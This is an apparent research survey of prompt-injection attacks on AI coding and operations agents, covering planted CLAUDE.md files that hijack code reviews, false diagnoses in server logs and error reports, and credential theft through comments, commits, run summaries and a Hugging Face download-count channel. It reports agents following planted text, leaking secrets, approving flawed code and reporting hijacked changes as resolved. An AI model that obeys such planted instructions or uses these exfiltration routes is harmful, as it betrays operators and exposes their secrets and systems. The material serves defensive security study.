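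Attacks in the text of a pull request or issue mostly failed. None succeeded against six of the nine models, including all three Claude models. Both attacks that applied to GPT-4o mini succeeded, as did one of four against each of the two Gemini Flash models. In total, config-file attacks succeeded in 14 of 18 combinations of model and attack, and text attacks in four of 30. These totals are only roughly comparable, because the text attacks include some that differ from the config-file attacks. The 14 closest comparisons cover the seven models vulnerable to config-file attacks. In ten of them, the config file worked and the pull request's text failed. In the other four, both worked.

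The exact wording made little difference in the one set-up where the researchers varied it. They had a model write ten paraphrases of two attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of them succeeded when placed in CLAUDE.md but failed in the pull request's description.

With only five runs, an attack that never succeeded could still have a true success rate of up to 43%, and one that always succeeded could have a true rate as low as 57%. The researchers also tested each model only in its own vendor's workflow, so differences between vendors may come from the harness as well as the model. The newest Claude and GPT models they tested resisted where older ones had not, but the newest Gemini model did not. The researchers told the vendors about the flaws before publishing, so the products may have changed since. Nakibly and Babo's test of newer models did not include configuration files, so it doesn't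 show whether those models would resist attacks through such files.

A real attempt suggests that models can sometimes detect planted instructions. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes an automated GitHub account that attacked several well-known projects in February 2026. The account opened a pull request on ambient-code/platform that replaced the contents of CLAUDE.md with instructions to alter the project's front page, commit the change and post a false approval. The project's workflow used `pull_request_target`, checked out the fork's files and allowed any user to start the agent. The harness loaded the planted file, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to follow it and warned the maintainers. The account tried again with text that resembled an ordinary review policy, and the model refused again.

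In the second attempt, the model had read the list of changes and recognised that its instructions came from the pull request under review. A model that sees both a planted file and the changes therefore has some evidence of where the file came from, so Isbarov and colleagues go too far when they write that a model can't tell such a file from the owner's instructions once the harness has loaded it. But the bot asked for conspicuous vandalism, and a request to ignore one category of flaw is much easier to mistake for a real policy. The workflow also limited the agent to a few commands for reading and commenting, with none for editing files or committing changes.

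### Manipulated code reviews

GitInject's main test of judgment uses a small security flaw. Websites often put a secret token in their forms so that another site can't make a logged-in visitor's browser submit a request unnoticed. The server compares the token it receives with the one it expects, and this comparison should take the same time whether or not the tokens match. An ordinary comparison can finish sooner when an early character is wrong, so an attacker who measures the delay may be able to work out the token piece by piece.

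The attacker's pull request adds such a check to a copy of Flask, a Python web framework. The check uses an ordinary comparison, but a comment above it falsely describes it as constant-time. The pull request also adds a CLAUDE.md file with a section on the limits of the review. According to this section, a separate security team examines the security utilities, so the reviewer should not comment on how they compare values.

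Claude followed the restriction. It wrote that the code handled the token comparison appropriately, and it raised only points unrelated to security. When the researchers repeated the review without the file, Claude reported the flaw. This difference makes the case a hijacking rather than a missed bug. The flaw is modest because such small delays are hard to measure over a network, but an attacker could write a similar restriction to hide a worse one.

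Removing the agent's shell commands stopped the credential thefts that Isbarov and colleagues tested, but it had no effect on this attack. The false assurance may do little harm if a maintainer reads the code anyway, but a project that merges changes on the agent's approval would accept the flaw.

An attacker can also mislead an AI reviewer without a configuration file. In GitInject, a pull request description with a false audit notice and an instruction to approve the change failed on all the Claude models. But an attacker can argue for the change instead of giving orders. In the tests in *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026), a model wrote pull requests that reintroduced 33 known flaws into software, and revised its arguments when the reviewer objected. The reviewers were Claude Code and CodeRabbit, a commercial review service.

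One of these pull requests removed an access check and included a false formal proof that nobody could get around the remaining controls. The reviewer gave the change ten out of ten for security. Another pull request described a safety check as "security-theater", and the reviewer agreed. The method failed only once with CodeRabbit, on a flaw involving a conspicuously dangerous function, which CodeRabbit flagged in every round whatever the description said. GitInject's low success rate for description text therefore applies only to the attacks it used, and doesn't show that reviewers are safe from persuasive descriptions.

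Later work extends these tests. *SEVRA-BENCH* (2026) contains 1,062 pull requests that reintroduce vulnerabilities and come with misleading explanations. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (2026) studies an attacker who uses the reviewer's objections to rewrite the code itself, and checks after each rewrite that the flaw is still there. An attack that misleads the agent only through the code is not hijacking, but a maintainer who relies on the agent's approval will still merge the flaw.

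### GitLab and Hugging Face

Config-file injection needs only a checkout that includes the attacker's file and a harness that trusts it, so it should also work outside GitHub. Isbarov and colleagues also tested the theft and the manipulated review against Claude Code on GitLab, another code host, and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. Both attacks succeeded in all five runs on each platform when the instructions were in CLAUDE.md.

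The same instructions failed every time on GitHub and GitLab when placed in a pull request's description. On Hugging Face, the theft worked in all five runs and the manipulated review worked in one. Isbarov and colleagues suspect that the Hugging Face agent doesn't separate the description from the operator's instructions, but they did not examine the agent to find out.

The researchers wrote the GitLab and Hugging Face workflows themselves, using Anthropic's command-line agent. The results show that the weakness isn't specific to GitHub, but they don't cover GitLab's AI product, Duo, or other common pipeline systems such as Jenkins.

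### What simulated tests missed

Researchers often test agents in a simulation, where a program returns invented results for each tool call. This takes fewer resources than running real workflows, but an attack on a pipeline can depend on details that the simulation leaves out. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulated benchmarks with their own live results on 69 combinations of attack, model and task, in which the attack had worked 14 times and failed 55 times.

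Of the three, AgentDojo detected the most successful attacks, but it still classified ten of the 14 as failures, a miss rate of 71%. InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14 because they predicted failure every time. AgentDojo also predicted success for eight attacks that had failed live, so it matched the live outcomes less often overall, 74% of the time against 80% for the other two.

Most of the misses occur because the simulation has no copy of the job token in the local Git settings, where the checkout step may leave one on a real runner. A model that follows the attacker's instruction therefore finds nothing, and the benchmark records a failed attack. The benchmark can also record a success that would fail on a real runner, when the simulation exposes a variable or allows a network connection that the runner would hide or block.

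The miss rates partly reflect which attacks the researchers chose. Six of their ten attack tasks needed something that exists only on a live runner, and two others relied on steps that a live runner blocks. Isbarov and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks were not designed for pipelines, and that a simulator with a more realistic runner would do better. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how these benchmarks perform on other kinds of agent.

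Live tests can also go wrong if the researcher uses the wrong account. In one experiment, a failed test wrote the attacker's instructions into a build log. An agent that repairs broken builds read them and moved a release label to unreviewed code in all five runs. But the researchers had used the repository owner's account. When they repeated the attack from an outsider's fork, the workflow's job never ran, because the workflow first checks a field that GitHub leaves empty in that case. They dropped the attack from their results because only someone who could already push code to the repository could have carried it out.

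## Instructions hidden in logs, alerts and error reports

Isbarov and colleagues dropped their build-log attack because it required the attacker to already be able to push code. But anyone can send requests to a public website, and the site records many of them in its logs.

### How a stranger's text gets into telemetry

When a request fails, the server usually records part of it so that engineers can find the cause. If a visitor asks for a page that doesn't exist, the log typically contains the address they requested. After a failed login, it often contains the user name they typed. Many logs also include the user agent, a line of text that identifies the visitor's browser, which the visitor can change to anything.

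An attacker can plant text in the log by putting it in one of these fields and sending a request that will fail. The attacker doesn't need to break into the server, because the service itself writes the entry. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) argues that cloud providers are right to record such fields faithfully, but that doing so passes the attacker's text to every program that reads the log. Decoys, which are fake resources that defenders set up to attract intruders, can make the problem worse, because an intruder who can write to one has good reason to expect that a defender will read the result.

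In an older technique called log injection, an attacker often uses special characters to forge log entries or cut them short. Strict formatting rules can prevent that, but they don't stop text planted in a legitimate field of a correctly formatted entry, as Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues explain in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (2026). They call this technique telemetry injection because the text can reach traces and metrics as well as logs.

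### AIOpsDoom

Pasquini and colleagues built AIOpsDoom, an automated attack on agents that diagnose faults and propose repairs. They assumed that the attacker can use only the target's public interface and doesn't know what agent or model the operator runs, or what requests the server records in its logs.

The tool first explores the site and lists the places that accept input. Through ordinary scanning, the attacker learns some of the software in use, such as the type of web server. The attacker then chooses a change that would weaken the system but could pass for a routine repair. The tool sends malformed requests with the attacker's text in as many fields as possible. On one test application, 120 requests produced 29 telemetry entries that contained the text.

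The same requests cause a burst of errors, which looks like a real fault. In the main tests, more than 100 errors within a minute raised an alert that started the agent. The agent collected metrics, logs and traces, including an entry that named a cause for the errors and recommended a repair.

In one run, the attacker caused errors by requesting things that didn't exist, and planted text that attributed them to the web server's outdated encryption support. The text recommended adding a new source of software packages and upgrading the server from it. An attacker who controlled that source could have installed any program. The agent, which used GPT-4o, accepted both the diagnosis and the repair. It also looked up the server's exact version, which the planted text had not mentioned, and added it to the explanation. Pasquini and colleagues expect true internal details like this to help a false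 diagnosis get past human reviewers, but they did not test this on people.

The full experiment used three demonstration applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel-booking system. The researchers ran two types of agent on each application. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Flash also supervises its own workflow and takes past failures into account. Each agent ran on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. The attacker wanted the agent to apply one of three remedies: adding a malicious package source, downgrading a service to a version with known flaws, or weakening a security setting. This gave 36 combinations, and the researchers ran each one five times on a freshly reset system, for 180 trials.

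The attack succeeded in 90% of trials on average, with rates of 97% on the social network, 92% on the shop and 82% on the hotel system. (The paper's breakdown of failures lists 13 for the hotel system, which would make its rate 78%.) On the hotel system, an attacker could reach only the traces, which recorded only the addresses of requests. Web addresses can't contain spaces or some punctuation, so the system replaced these with codes, and the agent often ignored the garbled text. On the shop, only 5.5% of the requests left planted text in the telemetry, but this was usually enough for the attack to succeed.

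The choice of agent made little difference, but the model mattered more. The attack succeeded 96% of the time against GPT-4o and 84% of the time against GPT-4.1. The attack also worked without an alert. When the researchers started a Flash agent with GPT-4.1 on a schedule and asked it to look for faults, it proposed the attacker's remedy in 11 of 15 runs.

A trial counted as a success if the agent's remedy matched the one the attacker wanted. Another model judged this, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 runs they checked by hand. The 90% is therefore how often the agent proposed the attacker's remedy, not how often the attacker took over a system. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) goes further than these figures when it says the agents compromised their own clusters, or groups of servers. In a fully automated system, though, another agent may apply the remedy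 without asking anyone.

### Why a false diagnosis works better than a command

To test the effect of the wording, Pasquini and colleagues put the same kind of harmful repair after ten standard prompt injection phrases, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. They used the combination they considered easiest to attack, a ReAct agent with GPT-4o on the social network, and ran each phrase three times. None of the attacks succeeded. The agent recognised the text as malicious in just over half the runs and ignored the text in most of the others.

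Even after thirty failures, the true success rate could be as high as about 11%. The phrases were also weak attacks. Several came from attempts to jailbreak chatbots, including a request for help with a novel and a complaint about a late order, and would be clearly out of place in a server log. The test shows that stock phrases fail, but other direct instructions might still work.

Pasquini and colleagues call their method adversarial reward-hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, an AI system finds a shortcut that scores well without doing the task as its designers intended. In the adversarial version, the attacker supplies the shortcut. The agent's task is to find a cause and a repair, and the planted text offers both, so the agent can accept them without abandoning that task. The attacker can also make the evidence fit the false diagnosis, because the attacker caused the errors it explains.

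Training a model to reject commands that conflict with its instructions gives little protection against this, because the operator did ask for a diagnosis based on the logs. The agent overlooks where the advice appears. A log entry about an unknown user should not contain instructions for repairing the web server. GPT-4.1 detected such inconsistencies more often than GPT-4o but still missed most of them.

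### Why injection detectors missed it

Some operators run a detector, a program that checks incoming text for planted instructions before the agent acts on it. Pasquini and colleagues applied three detectors to every line their agents received. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed all the planted texts, and DataSentinel, a detector from academic research, missed 85%. None of the three flagged a clean line.

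A false diagnosis contains little that such detectors look for, because it doesn't tell the model to disregard anything. The surrounding log entry also makes it harder to detect. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested detectors on 32 attacks placed in cloud logs and similar records. Prompt Shields and an open-source classifier each caught one, and Google's Model Armor caught none. According to Shah, the detectors recognised the same texts when the log formatting was absent. Timestamps, severity levels and service names apparently make a planted command look like normal operational writing. Pasquini and colleagues' own defence, AIOpsShield, replaces strangers' text with neutral labels before the agent reads it, rather than trying to recognise attacks.

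### Tests on newer models

The AIOpsDoom study tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1, so its success rates are out of date. Shah tested eight models in April 2026, some of them much newer. The attacks were commands hidden in material from Amazon's cloud, including application logs, build output and audit records. Each agent could read this material and request commands, which the test harness recorded but did not execute. Shah ran each of the 32 attacks five times on each model, and also ran ten harmless records as controls.

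| Model | Requested the planted command word for word | Requested any risky command under attack | Requested a risky command in the harmless controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
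| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied the attacker's command, but it requested some other risky command in 19.4% of attempts. It requested none in the controls, which contained no attack, so the planted text probably influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 requested risky commands about as often in the controls as under attack. Some controls described incidents that engineers had already resolved, which Shah included to see whether a model would repeat the old repair.

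Shah concludes that models can detect an attack and still act on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this when it removed a suspicious web address from one planted command and then requested the rest of it, a change to a production setting. The totals don't establish the conclusion, because detection and action may have occurred in different attempts. Sonnet 4.6, for example, detected the injection in 115 of 160 attempts and requested a risky command in 31, and the two groups need not overlap.

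The wording also mattered here. GPT-4o resisted an attack labelled as a system override in all five attempts, but followed one that cited a fictitious company procedure in all five.

When Shah told the agents to report their findings and not to carry out repairs, Llama still requested the planted command in 30% of attempts, and no other model did so in more than 2%. Shah counted only commands, so an agent that recommended the attacker's repair in its report would pass, but it would count as hijacked in the AIOpsDoom study. This difference may partly explain why 96% of attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in one study and 52.5% in the other.

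*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested whether an attacker's message in a log entry could make a model classify an attack as harmless. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, artificial log entries that each contained evidence of a network attack and a message from the attacker. An order to ignore previous instructions never made the model classify an attack as harmless, but a note that claimed to come from a security administrator did so in 68% of cases when the researchers used no defence.

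Summaries were easier to manipulate. Without a defence, text that imitated the end of the log and then gave a false verdict worked in 96% of cases. Most of the summaries left out the attack or played it down instead of giving it a false label, so a monitoring program that looked only for false labels would miss them. With the strongest defence, which limited the model to fixed forms of answer, the manipulation still worked in 38% of cases.

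An attacker may also want an agent to overreact, for example by cutting off a healthy server. *OpenSec* (2026), a test environment for agents that respond to security incidents, subtracts half a point when the agent contains the wrong target and two points when it breaks a safety rule after reading planted text.

### Agentjacking through Sentry

Attackers can plant instructions more easily through error-tracking services than through failed requests. Sentry, a popular error-tracking service, collects error reports from websites and applications. Websites that use it commonly include a key called a DSN in their public code so that visitors' browsers can submit reports. Sentry describes the key as safe to publish because it allows writing but not reading. However, anyone who copies the key can report an error that never happened.

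Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (June 2026) describes an attack that Tenet calls agentjacking. The attacker submits a false error report to Sentry containing a command formatted to look like Sentry's own advice. When a developer later asks a coding agent to fix the outstanding errors, the agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server and runs the command with the developer's permissions. The attacker's program can then read cloud keys, code-host tokens and other credentials on the machine.

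Tenet found 2,388 organisations with valid keys that would accept a false report. An attacker could plant text at any of them, but the figure doesn't show how many have developers who connected an agent to Sentry. The stronger evidence is that more than 100 agents acted on Tenet's planted errors. Tenet describes this as controlled testing, but SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* reports that it went beyond the laboratory and that AI assistants at more than 100 companies ran the test code.

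The reported success rate of 85% is harder to interpret. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) gives it as the rate across the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, while Forkast attributes it to Claude Code alone. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that the figure came from controlled tests, so it is probably not the share of real companies that fell for the attack. Without the number of attempts and the models behind each agent, the figure shows little more than that the attack often worked.

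Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. The Next Web reports that Sentry added a filter for one string but declined to attempt a complete fix, which it called "technically not defensible". Sentry's position is reasonable, because its service has to accept reports from browsers it can't identify. It could still mark which parts of a report came from outside, but this would help only if the agent heeded the marks. According to Muncaster, the agents ran Tenet's code even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data.

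### When a blocked request carries the attack

In August 2026, Tenet presented a related attack it calls Ghostjacking at the DEF CON security conference. The attacker sends a request that a firewall from Cloudflare, a company that routes and protects web traffic, correctly blocks. The firewall logs the request word for word, including instructions disguised as a finding from a security scanner. When an analyst asks an agent to review the event, the agent changes the organisation's DNS settings to send its traffic to the attacker, then reports the problem as resolved. The attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*.

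SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that the model was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same model had never copied a planted command in Shah's 160 attempts. The two tests used different tools and counted different outcomes, but how the attackers prepared may matter more. Shah wrote a fixed set of attacks and ran them on every model, whereas Tenet describes using one AI agent to develop an attack on another, learning from each refusal which wording the target would accept. A model's resistance to a fixed set of attacks is therefore a poor guide to how well it will resist an attacker who keeps revising them.

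Tenet also found more than 2,700 exposed keys for the monitoring service Datadog. An attacker could use these keys to plant a false alert. In Tenet's demonstration, Claude Code read such an alert and ran the attacker's program. In another demonstration, Sentry's AI agent repeated a false repair as its own finding, which a coding agent then trusted.

Tenet identified at least 48 organisations with a Cloudflare set-up potentially susceptible to ghostjacking, six of them in the Fortune 500. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable, which is much more than the evidence supports. Nearly half of these companies use Cloudflare, and a similar share use Datadog, but the attack also requires an agent that reads the logs and can make changes.

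Tenet sells security products for agents, and its claim that nothing catches agentjacking is too strong. Firewalls and similar tools may detect only authorised activity. But Tenet's own free tool blocks outgoing connections by default and requires a person to approve commands, and neither measure depends on recognising the attack.

Sonnet 4.6 is no longer a new model either. Most of the newer models in Nakibly and Babo's test did better, but that test used existing texts from GitHub. It did not include telemetry or attacks revised until they worked on those models.

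### How far the evidence extends to network devices

These experiments used web applications, cloud records and error-tracking services. None tested an agent that manages routers or switches. Tenet's Cloudflare attack comes closest because it redirected traffic, but it did so by changing settings in an online service.

The same route probably exists on network devices. A router may log the user name from a failed login, and its list of connected machines often shows names supplied by those machines. These fields are usually short, so it is harder to fit a convincing diagnosis into them. The hotel system's results suggest that injected text works less well when the format distorts it, though the attack on that system still succeeded in about four out of five trials.

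*NetInjectBench* (2026) tests agents on network operations more directly. It measures how often planted text leads an agent to choose an unsafe tool, such as one that changes a device's configuration without verified approval or reveals the network's layout. It also includes changes that the agent should make, with a record that confirms the approved device, the exact change and the maintenance window, so an agent can't do well by refusing everything. Defences that relied on prompts or other models reduced unsafe choices but did not eliminate them. The benchmark judges which tool the agent chooses, so it doesn't directly measure damage to a working network.

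Bilal and colleagues include compromised operational evidence among the threats in their survey of network and IT operations. They separate results about operations agents from principles borrowed from other fields, so that readers don't assume a borrowed principle has been validated on an agent that can change live systems. AIOpsDoom is direct evidence about agents that repair web services. It is also a good reason to distrust the logs given to an agent that manages routers, but its 90% success rate can't be assumed to apply there.

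## How credentials and system information get out

An attacker who hijacks an agent through a bug report or a log entry can get data only if the agent can read it and put it where the attacker can see it. The agent doesn't have to publish the data itself, because a later step in the pipeline may post whatever the agent returns.

### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", gives a better-known rule that warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Access to private data and external communication correspond to the two conditions for a leak. Attackers gain control through the untrusted content, so the trifecta describes theft by prompt injection, while the two conditions also cover accidental leaks.

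An agent that can only comment on a public repository can still leak data to a stranger. The phrase "externally communicate" can mislead someone who runs a pipeline, because it suggests an internet connection. In Willison's own example, GitHub's MCP server could read private repositories and public issues, which an attacker might have written, and could open a pull request that exposed the private material. The operator therefore needs to know who can see each place the agent writes to. A comment on a private repository exposes data to an attacker only if the attacker can read that repository.

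Willison also writes that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent that has all three capabilities. That was a fair description in June 2025, but four of the five models in Nakibly and Babo's later test never followed the planted instructions. Theft is still possible when an agent has all three, and an attacker can keep rewording the instructions until they work.

Microsoft recommends a similar guideline, the Agents Rule of Two, which says a workflow should never combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. Because the rule includes changing things, it also covers attacks that take nothing from the runner, such as the attempt to add a malicious script to a documentation site.

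An agent that sorts public issues can't easily follow this rule, because it has to read strangers' text and write labels or comments. The secrets are the only thing the operator can remove. But RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, points out that even a job with very limited permissions holds the key for Anthropic's model, and that key is worth stealing. The operator has to let the harness use the key while keeping it out of reach of the agent's tools.

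### Where secrets are on a runner

Many of the secrets on a runner are in environment variables. A harness can leave them out of the shell it starts for the agent, but Linux exposes each running program's environment as a file that other programs under the same user account can often read. The agent may therefore still find the secrets in the harness's environment.

Claude Code Action had a related weakness until May 2026. If a workflow let outsiders start the agent, the action removed secrets from the environment of shell commands and could also run those commands in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. The file-reading tool had neither protection. It ran inside the harness's own process and could read the environment that contained the Anthropic key. Microsoft reported the problem on 29 April, and six days later Anthropic blocked the tool from reading the sensitive system files.

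If a workflow requests it, GitHub gives the job two environment variables that let it obtain a signed statement of its identity. Anthropic's action sends this statement to Anthropic's server and receives a token that can change the project's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. RyotaK found that an attacker who copied the two values could make the same exchange. The values are not stored as repository secrets, so an operator who listed only those secrets would miss them.

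Earlier steps in a job can also leave secrets in files, such as the job token in the local Git settings or the credentials that a cloud provider's login tool saves to disk. An agent with permission to read any file on the runner can find them without reading environment variables. Logs are another source, because a failed command may print the settings it used.

### Which outputs act as exits

The simplest way to get data out is to have the agent write it in a comment or an edited issue. RyotaK demonstrated this with the workflow that sorted issues for Claude Code's own repository. The text of a new issue imitated an error message, and the agent tried to recover by following the instructions in it. It read its environment and wrote the contents into the issue's description with its tool for updating issues. Agents that propose code can also leak data by putting it in a file and committing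 it.

GitHub shows logs and run summaries on a separate page, which anyone can open on a public repository but maintainers rarely check. Anthropic's action used to post a summary of its completed tasks there by default. Anthropic turned this off after RyotaK reported that the summary could contain a stolen token.

A web request can carry data in its address, and the owner of the receiving server can read that data in the server's log. An agent doesn't necessarily need a browsing tool to send data this way. GitHub's command for displaying an issue also accepts a web address, so an attacker could send data out through a command the agent is permitted to use for reading. Anthropic replaced the command with a version that accepts only an issue number.

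A public repository's workflow file is also public, so attackers can often look up the channels through which data can leave. Microsoft notes that an attacker can use the file to choose one.

### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, which describes attacks on three AI agents. The attacks used GitHub itself to deliver the instructions and collect the stolen credentials. The name comes from "command and control", the usual term for directing hijacked machines from an attacker's own servers. Guan found the first case alone, then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to test the same method on other agents.

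The first agent was Claude Code Security Review, which Anthropic offers for checking pull requests. Its harness inserted the pull request's title into the prompt without cleaning it, placed no limits on the model's tools and passed on all its environment variables. Guan opened a pull request and put instructions to run commands in the title. The model listed the running programs and their environment variables, and included the result in its review. The action then posted the review as a comment that presented the Anthropic key and the GitHub token as a security finding. The same text appeared in the run's log.

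Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid Guan $100. It blocked the command Guan had used to list the programs and added security advice to the documentation, but said the action was not designed to withstand prompt injection. Guan objects that other commands can read the same data. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Guan did not attempt a full bypass after the fix, so the objection was untested on this product. However, Microsoft found that a file-reading tool in the related Claude Code Action reached the same kind of secret without a shell command, which supports Guan's objection.

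Google's Gemini CLI Action put an issue's title, body and comments into the prompt. The researchers opened an issue with instructions in its title, then added comments that pressed the agent further. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that the comments included a fake section of instructions. The agent posted its Gemini key in a public comment. Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to the agent's instructions, but the agent kept the same tools, as Guan told SecurityWeek.

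GitHub's Copilot Agent was a harder target. When a user assigns it an issue, it writes code and opens a pull request. GitHub had added three protections around the model, but the attack got past all of them.

- A filter removed sensitive variables from the agent's shell. The harness and the MCP server still had them, and the shell could inspect both programs.
- A scanner checked each change for credentials before the agent uploaded it. It looked for known patterns, such as the letters with which GitHub's tokens begin. The instructions had the agent encode the data first, so the patterns no longer appeared.
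- A firewall limited the agent's outgoing connections to approved sites. GitHub was one of them, because the agent has to upload its work there.

The attacker filed an issue with a harmless visible request and hidden instructions. Someone on the project then had to assign the issue to Copilot without seeing the hidden instructions. Copilot committed a file that contained four credentials, including a GitHub token and a Copilot token, and the attacker could download the file from the pull request.

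GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan replied with the filter's reverse-engineered code as proof that GitHub had meant to prevent this. GitHub then reopened the report, called the problem a known architectural limitation, and paid $500. Lyons reported in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (2026) that none of the three vendors had published an advisory.

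The firewall worked as designed, but it could not distinguish a commit containing stolen data from one containing a repair. GitHub's plans for Actions, published in March 2026, include more narrowly scoped secrets and a firewall for outgoing connections, according to Techzine. The Copilot result suggests that attackers could still send data out through GitHub despite the new firewall if jobs can still upload there. Limiting the scope of secrets would reduce what an attacker could take this way.

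Guan calls the work the first public demonstration of one prompt injection pattern across three major agents, which is doubtful because Aikido's PromptPwnd tests had already covered Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents in December 2025. The Copilot attack is the more important contribution, because it defeated protections that did not depend on the model's judgment. Guan gives no success rates for the attacks. The Claude attack works only if a project gives secrets to runs started by outsiders' pull requests, which GitHub does not do by default for forks.

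### Three rounds against Claude Code Action

Anthropic patched Claude Code Action three times in about three months in response to work by Elad Meged, a founding engineer at the security company Novee. Notes on his August 2026 talk at the Black Hat security conference, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, describe each round.

Meged started with the mode in which somebody mentions the agent in an issue and Anthropic's default settings determine which tools it may use. Nobody approves each command in this mode, so the settings approved some in advance, including Git's command for uploading changes. The harness ran 23 checks for signs that an attacker had hidden a second command inside an approved one. However, the upload command has an option that names a program to run, and the checks treated the name as harmless text, so Git ran the program. Meged demonstrated this on Anthropic's own repository,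 exposing every secret in the workflow.

Anthropic then removed most shell commands, but Claude Code still automatically approved more than 40 reading commands. A separate, shorter list restricted some of them to the project's folder, but the agent could use the rest to read any file on the runner. Anthropic replied that it had never intended this restriction as a security barrier, but that it would be interested in a way to get data out. Meged found one, an option that copied every tool result into the run's public summary. Anthropic fixed that leak but did not change the reading commands.

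For the third round, Meged needed a new way to get the secret out. Claude Code could fetch pages from about 98 approved sites without asking permission, to look up documentation. One of them was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model and see how often people have downloaded it. Meged created 64 repositories there, one for each character that could occur in the secret. The agent fetched a file from the repository that matched the first character, which raised that repository's public download count by one. Repeating this for each character revealed the whole secret.

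MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the public CVE entry for this flaw (CVE-2026-54316), explains that Anthropic had approved the whole site, including pages that attackers controlled. An operator's own list of allowed tools made no difference. The flaw has a severity score of 6.0 and affected versions from 0.2.54 until the fix in 2.1.163. The record listed no known exploitation in June 2026. GitLab's advisory database credits Novee with reporting the flaw and notes that users with automatic updates had already received the fix.

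This method is slow because each download leaks only one character. A 40-character token takes 40 downloads, and a 10-kilobyte configuration file would take at least 10,000. An unusual number of requests might reveal the theft of a large file, but stealing a key or a version number takes very few.

Meged argues that prompt injection only delivered the attacks, and that the real flaws were in how the harness combined its decisions. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged gives the example of a harness that approves a command because it looks safe and then publishes the output by default. Neither decision is wrong on its own, but together they leak data. This explanation fits the public summary and the download counts well, but it fits the first round less well, because approving text that Git would run as a program was an ordinary checking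 error.

Meged could also tell from each patch where to look next. Anthropic's second and third fixes closed exits but left the agent able to read the secrets, so any exit Anthropic had overlooked was enough for another leak. Willison had observed in 2025 that vendors usually fix such leaks by closing the exit, and that the possible exits are almost limitless. Keeping the secret where the agent can't read it protects against exits that nobody has found yet.

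By default, only people with write access can start Anthropic's action, so an outsider would need a trusted user to mention the agent on the outsider's issue, or a flaw in the access check. RyotaK found such a flaw in the action's other mode, and Anthropic fixed it in January 2026. Help Net Security therefore goes too far in concluding that any organisation running one of these agents with its default settings is equally exposed. But the harness's command approvals are weak protection once an attacker's text reaches the model. RyotaK had reported about 50 ways around them by June 2026.

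Meged also found flaws in Google's and OpenAI's agents where one component trusted another's decision too much. All of the flaws now have patches, according to Witts (2026) in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*.

### System information that is not secret

Stolen credentials often come with other information. In Guan's demonstration, Copilot committed a 158-kilobyte file, and the four credentials made up a tiny part of it. The rest described the programs running on the machine and their settings. These details are of little use to an attacker if the machine is one of GitHub's temporary runners. But a company that operates its own runners may keep the same machine inside its network for months, and the details could then help an attacker plan a later break-in.

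System information helps an attacker most when it is hard to find elsewhere and stays accurate long enough to use. Even a coding agent's version number can help. Someone who learned in July 2026 that a company still used Claude Code 2.1.150 would have known that the Hugging Face exit was open there. The names of the agent's tools and its list of approved sites are similarly useful. Outsiders can read much of this in a public repository's workflow files, but they usually can't see a private project's set-up unless it leaks.

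Some of the hidden texts that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub relied on such details, since they named the target agent's real tools. Inside knowledge also helped Microsoft's researchers find a flaw in Claude Code Action. An AI model first tested it from the outside for an hour and found nothing. The researchers then gave the model the source code, directed its work themselves and found the flaw, though the extra human help may explain part of the difference.

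Secret scanners miss this kind of information because they look for text with a known form. GitHub says the scanner that checks its Copilot agent's code detects sensitive information such as API keys. These keys often begin with fixed letters and have a standard length, so a program can recognise them. A version number has no such marker, and almost every good bug report includes one.

An operator can add rules for the organisation's own host names and internal network addresses. These rules would catch an agent that copied a line from a configuration file into a public comment, but not one that wrote in its own words that the main office's router had missed its last two updates. Stricter rules would also block legitimate reports, because an engineer repairing that router needs the same facts.

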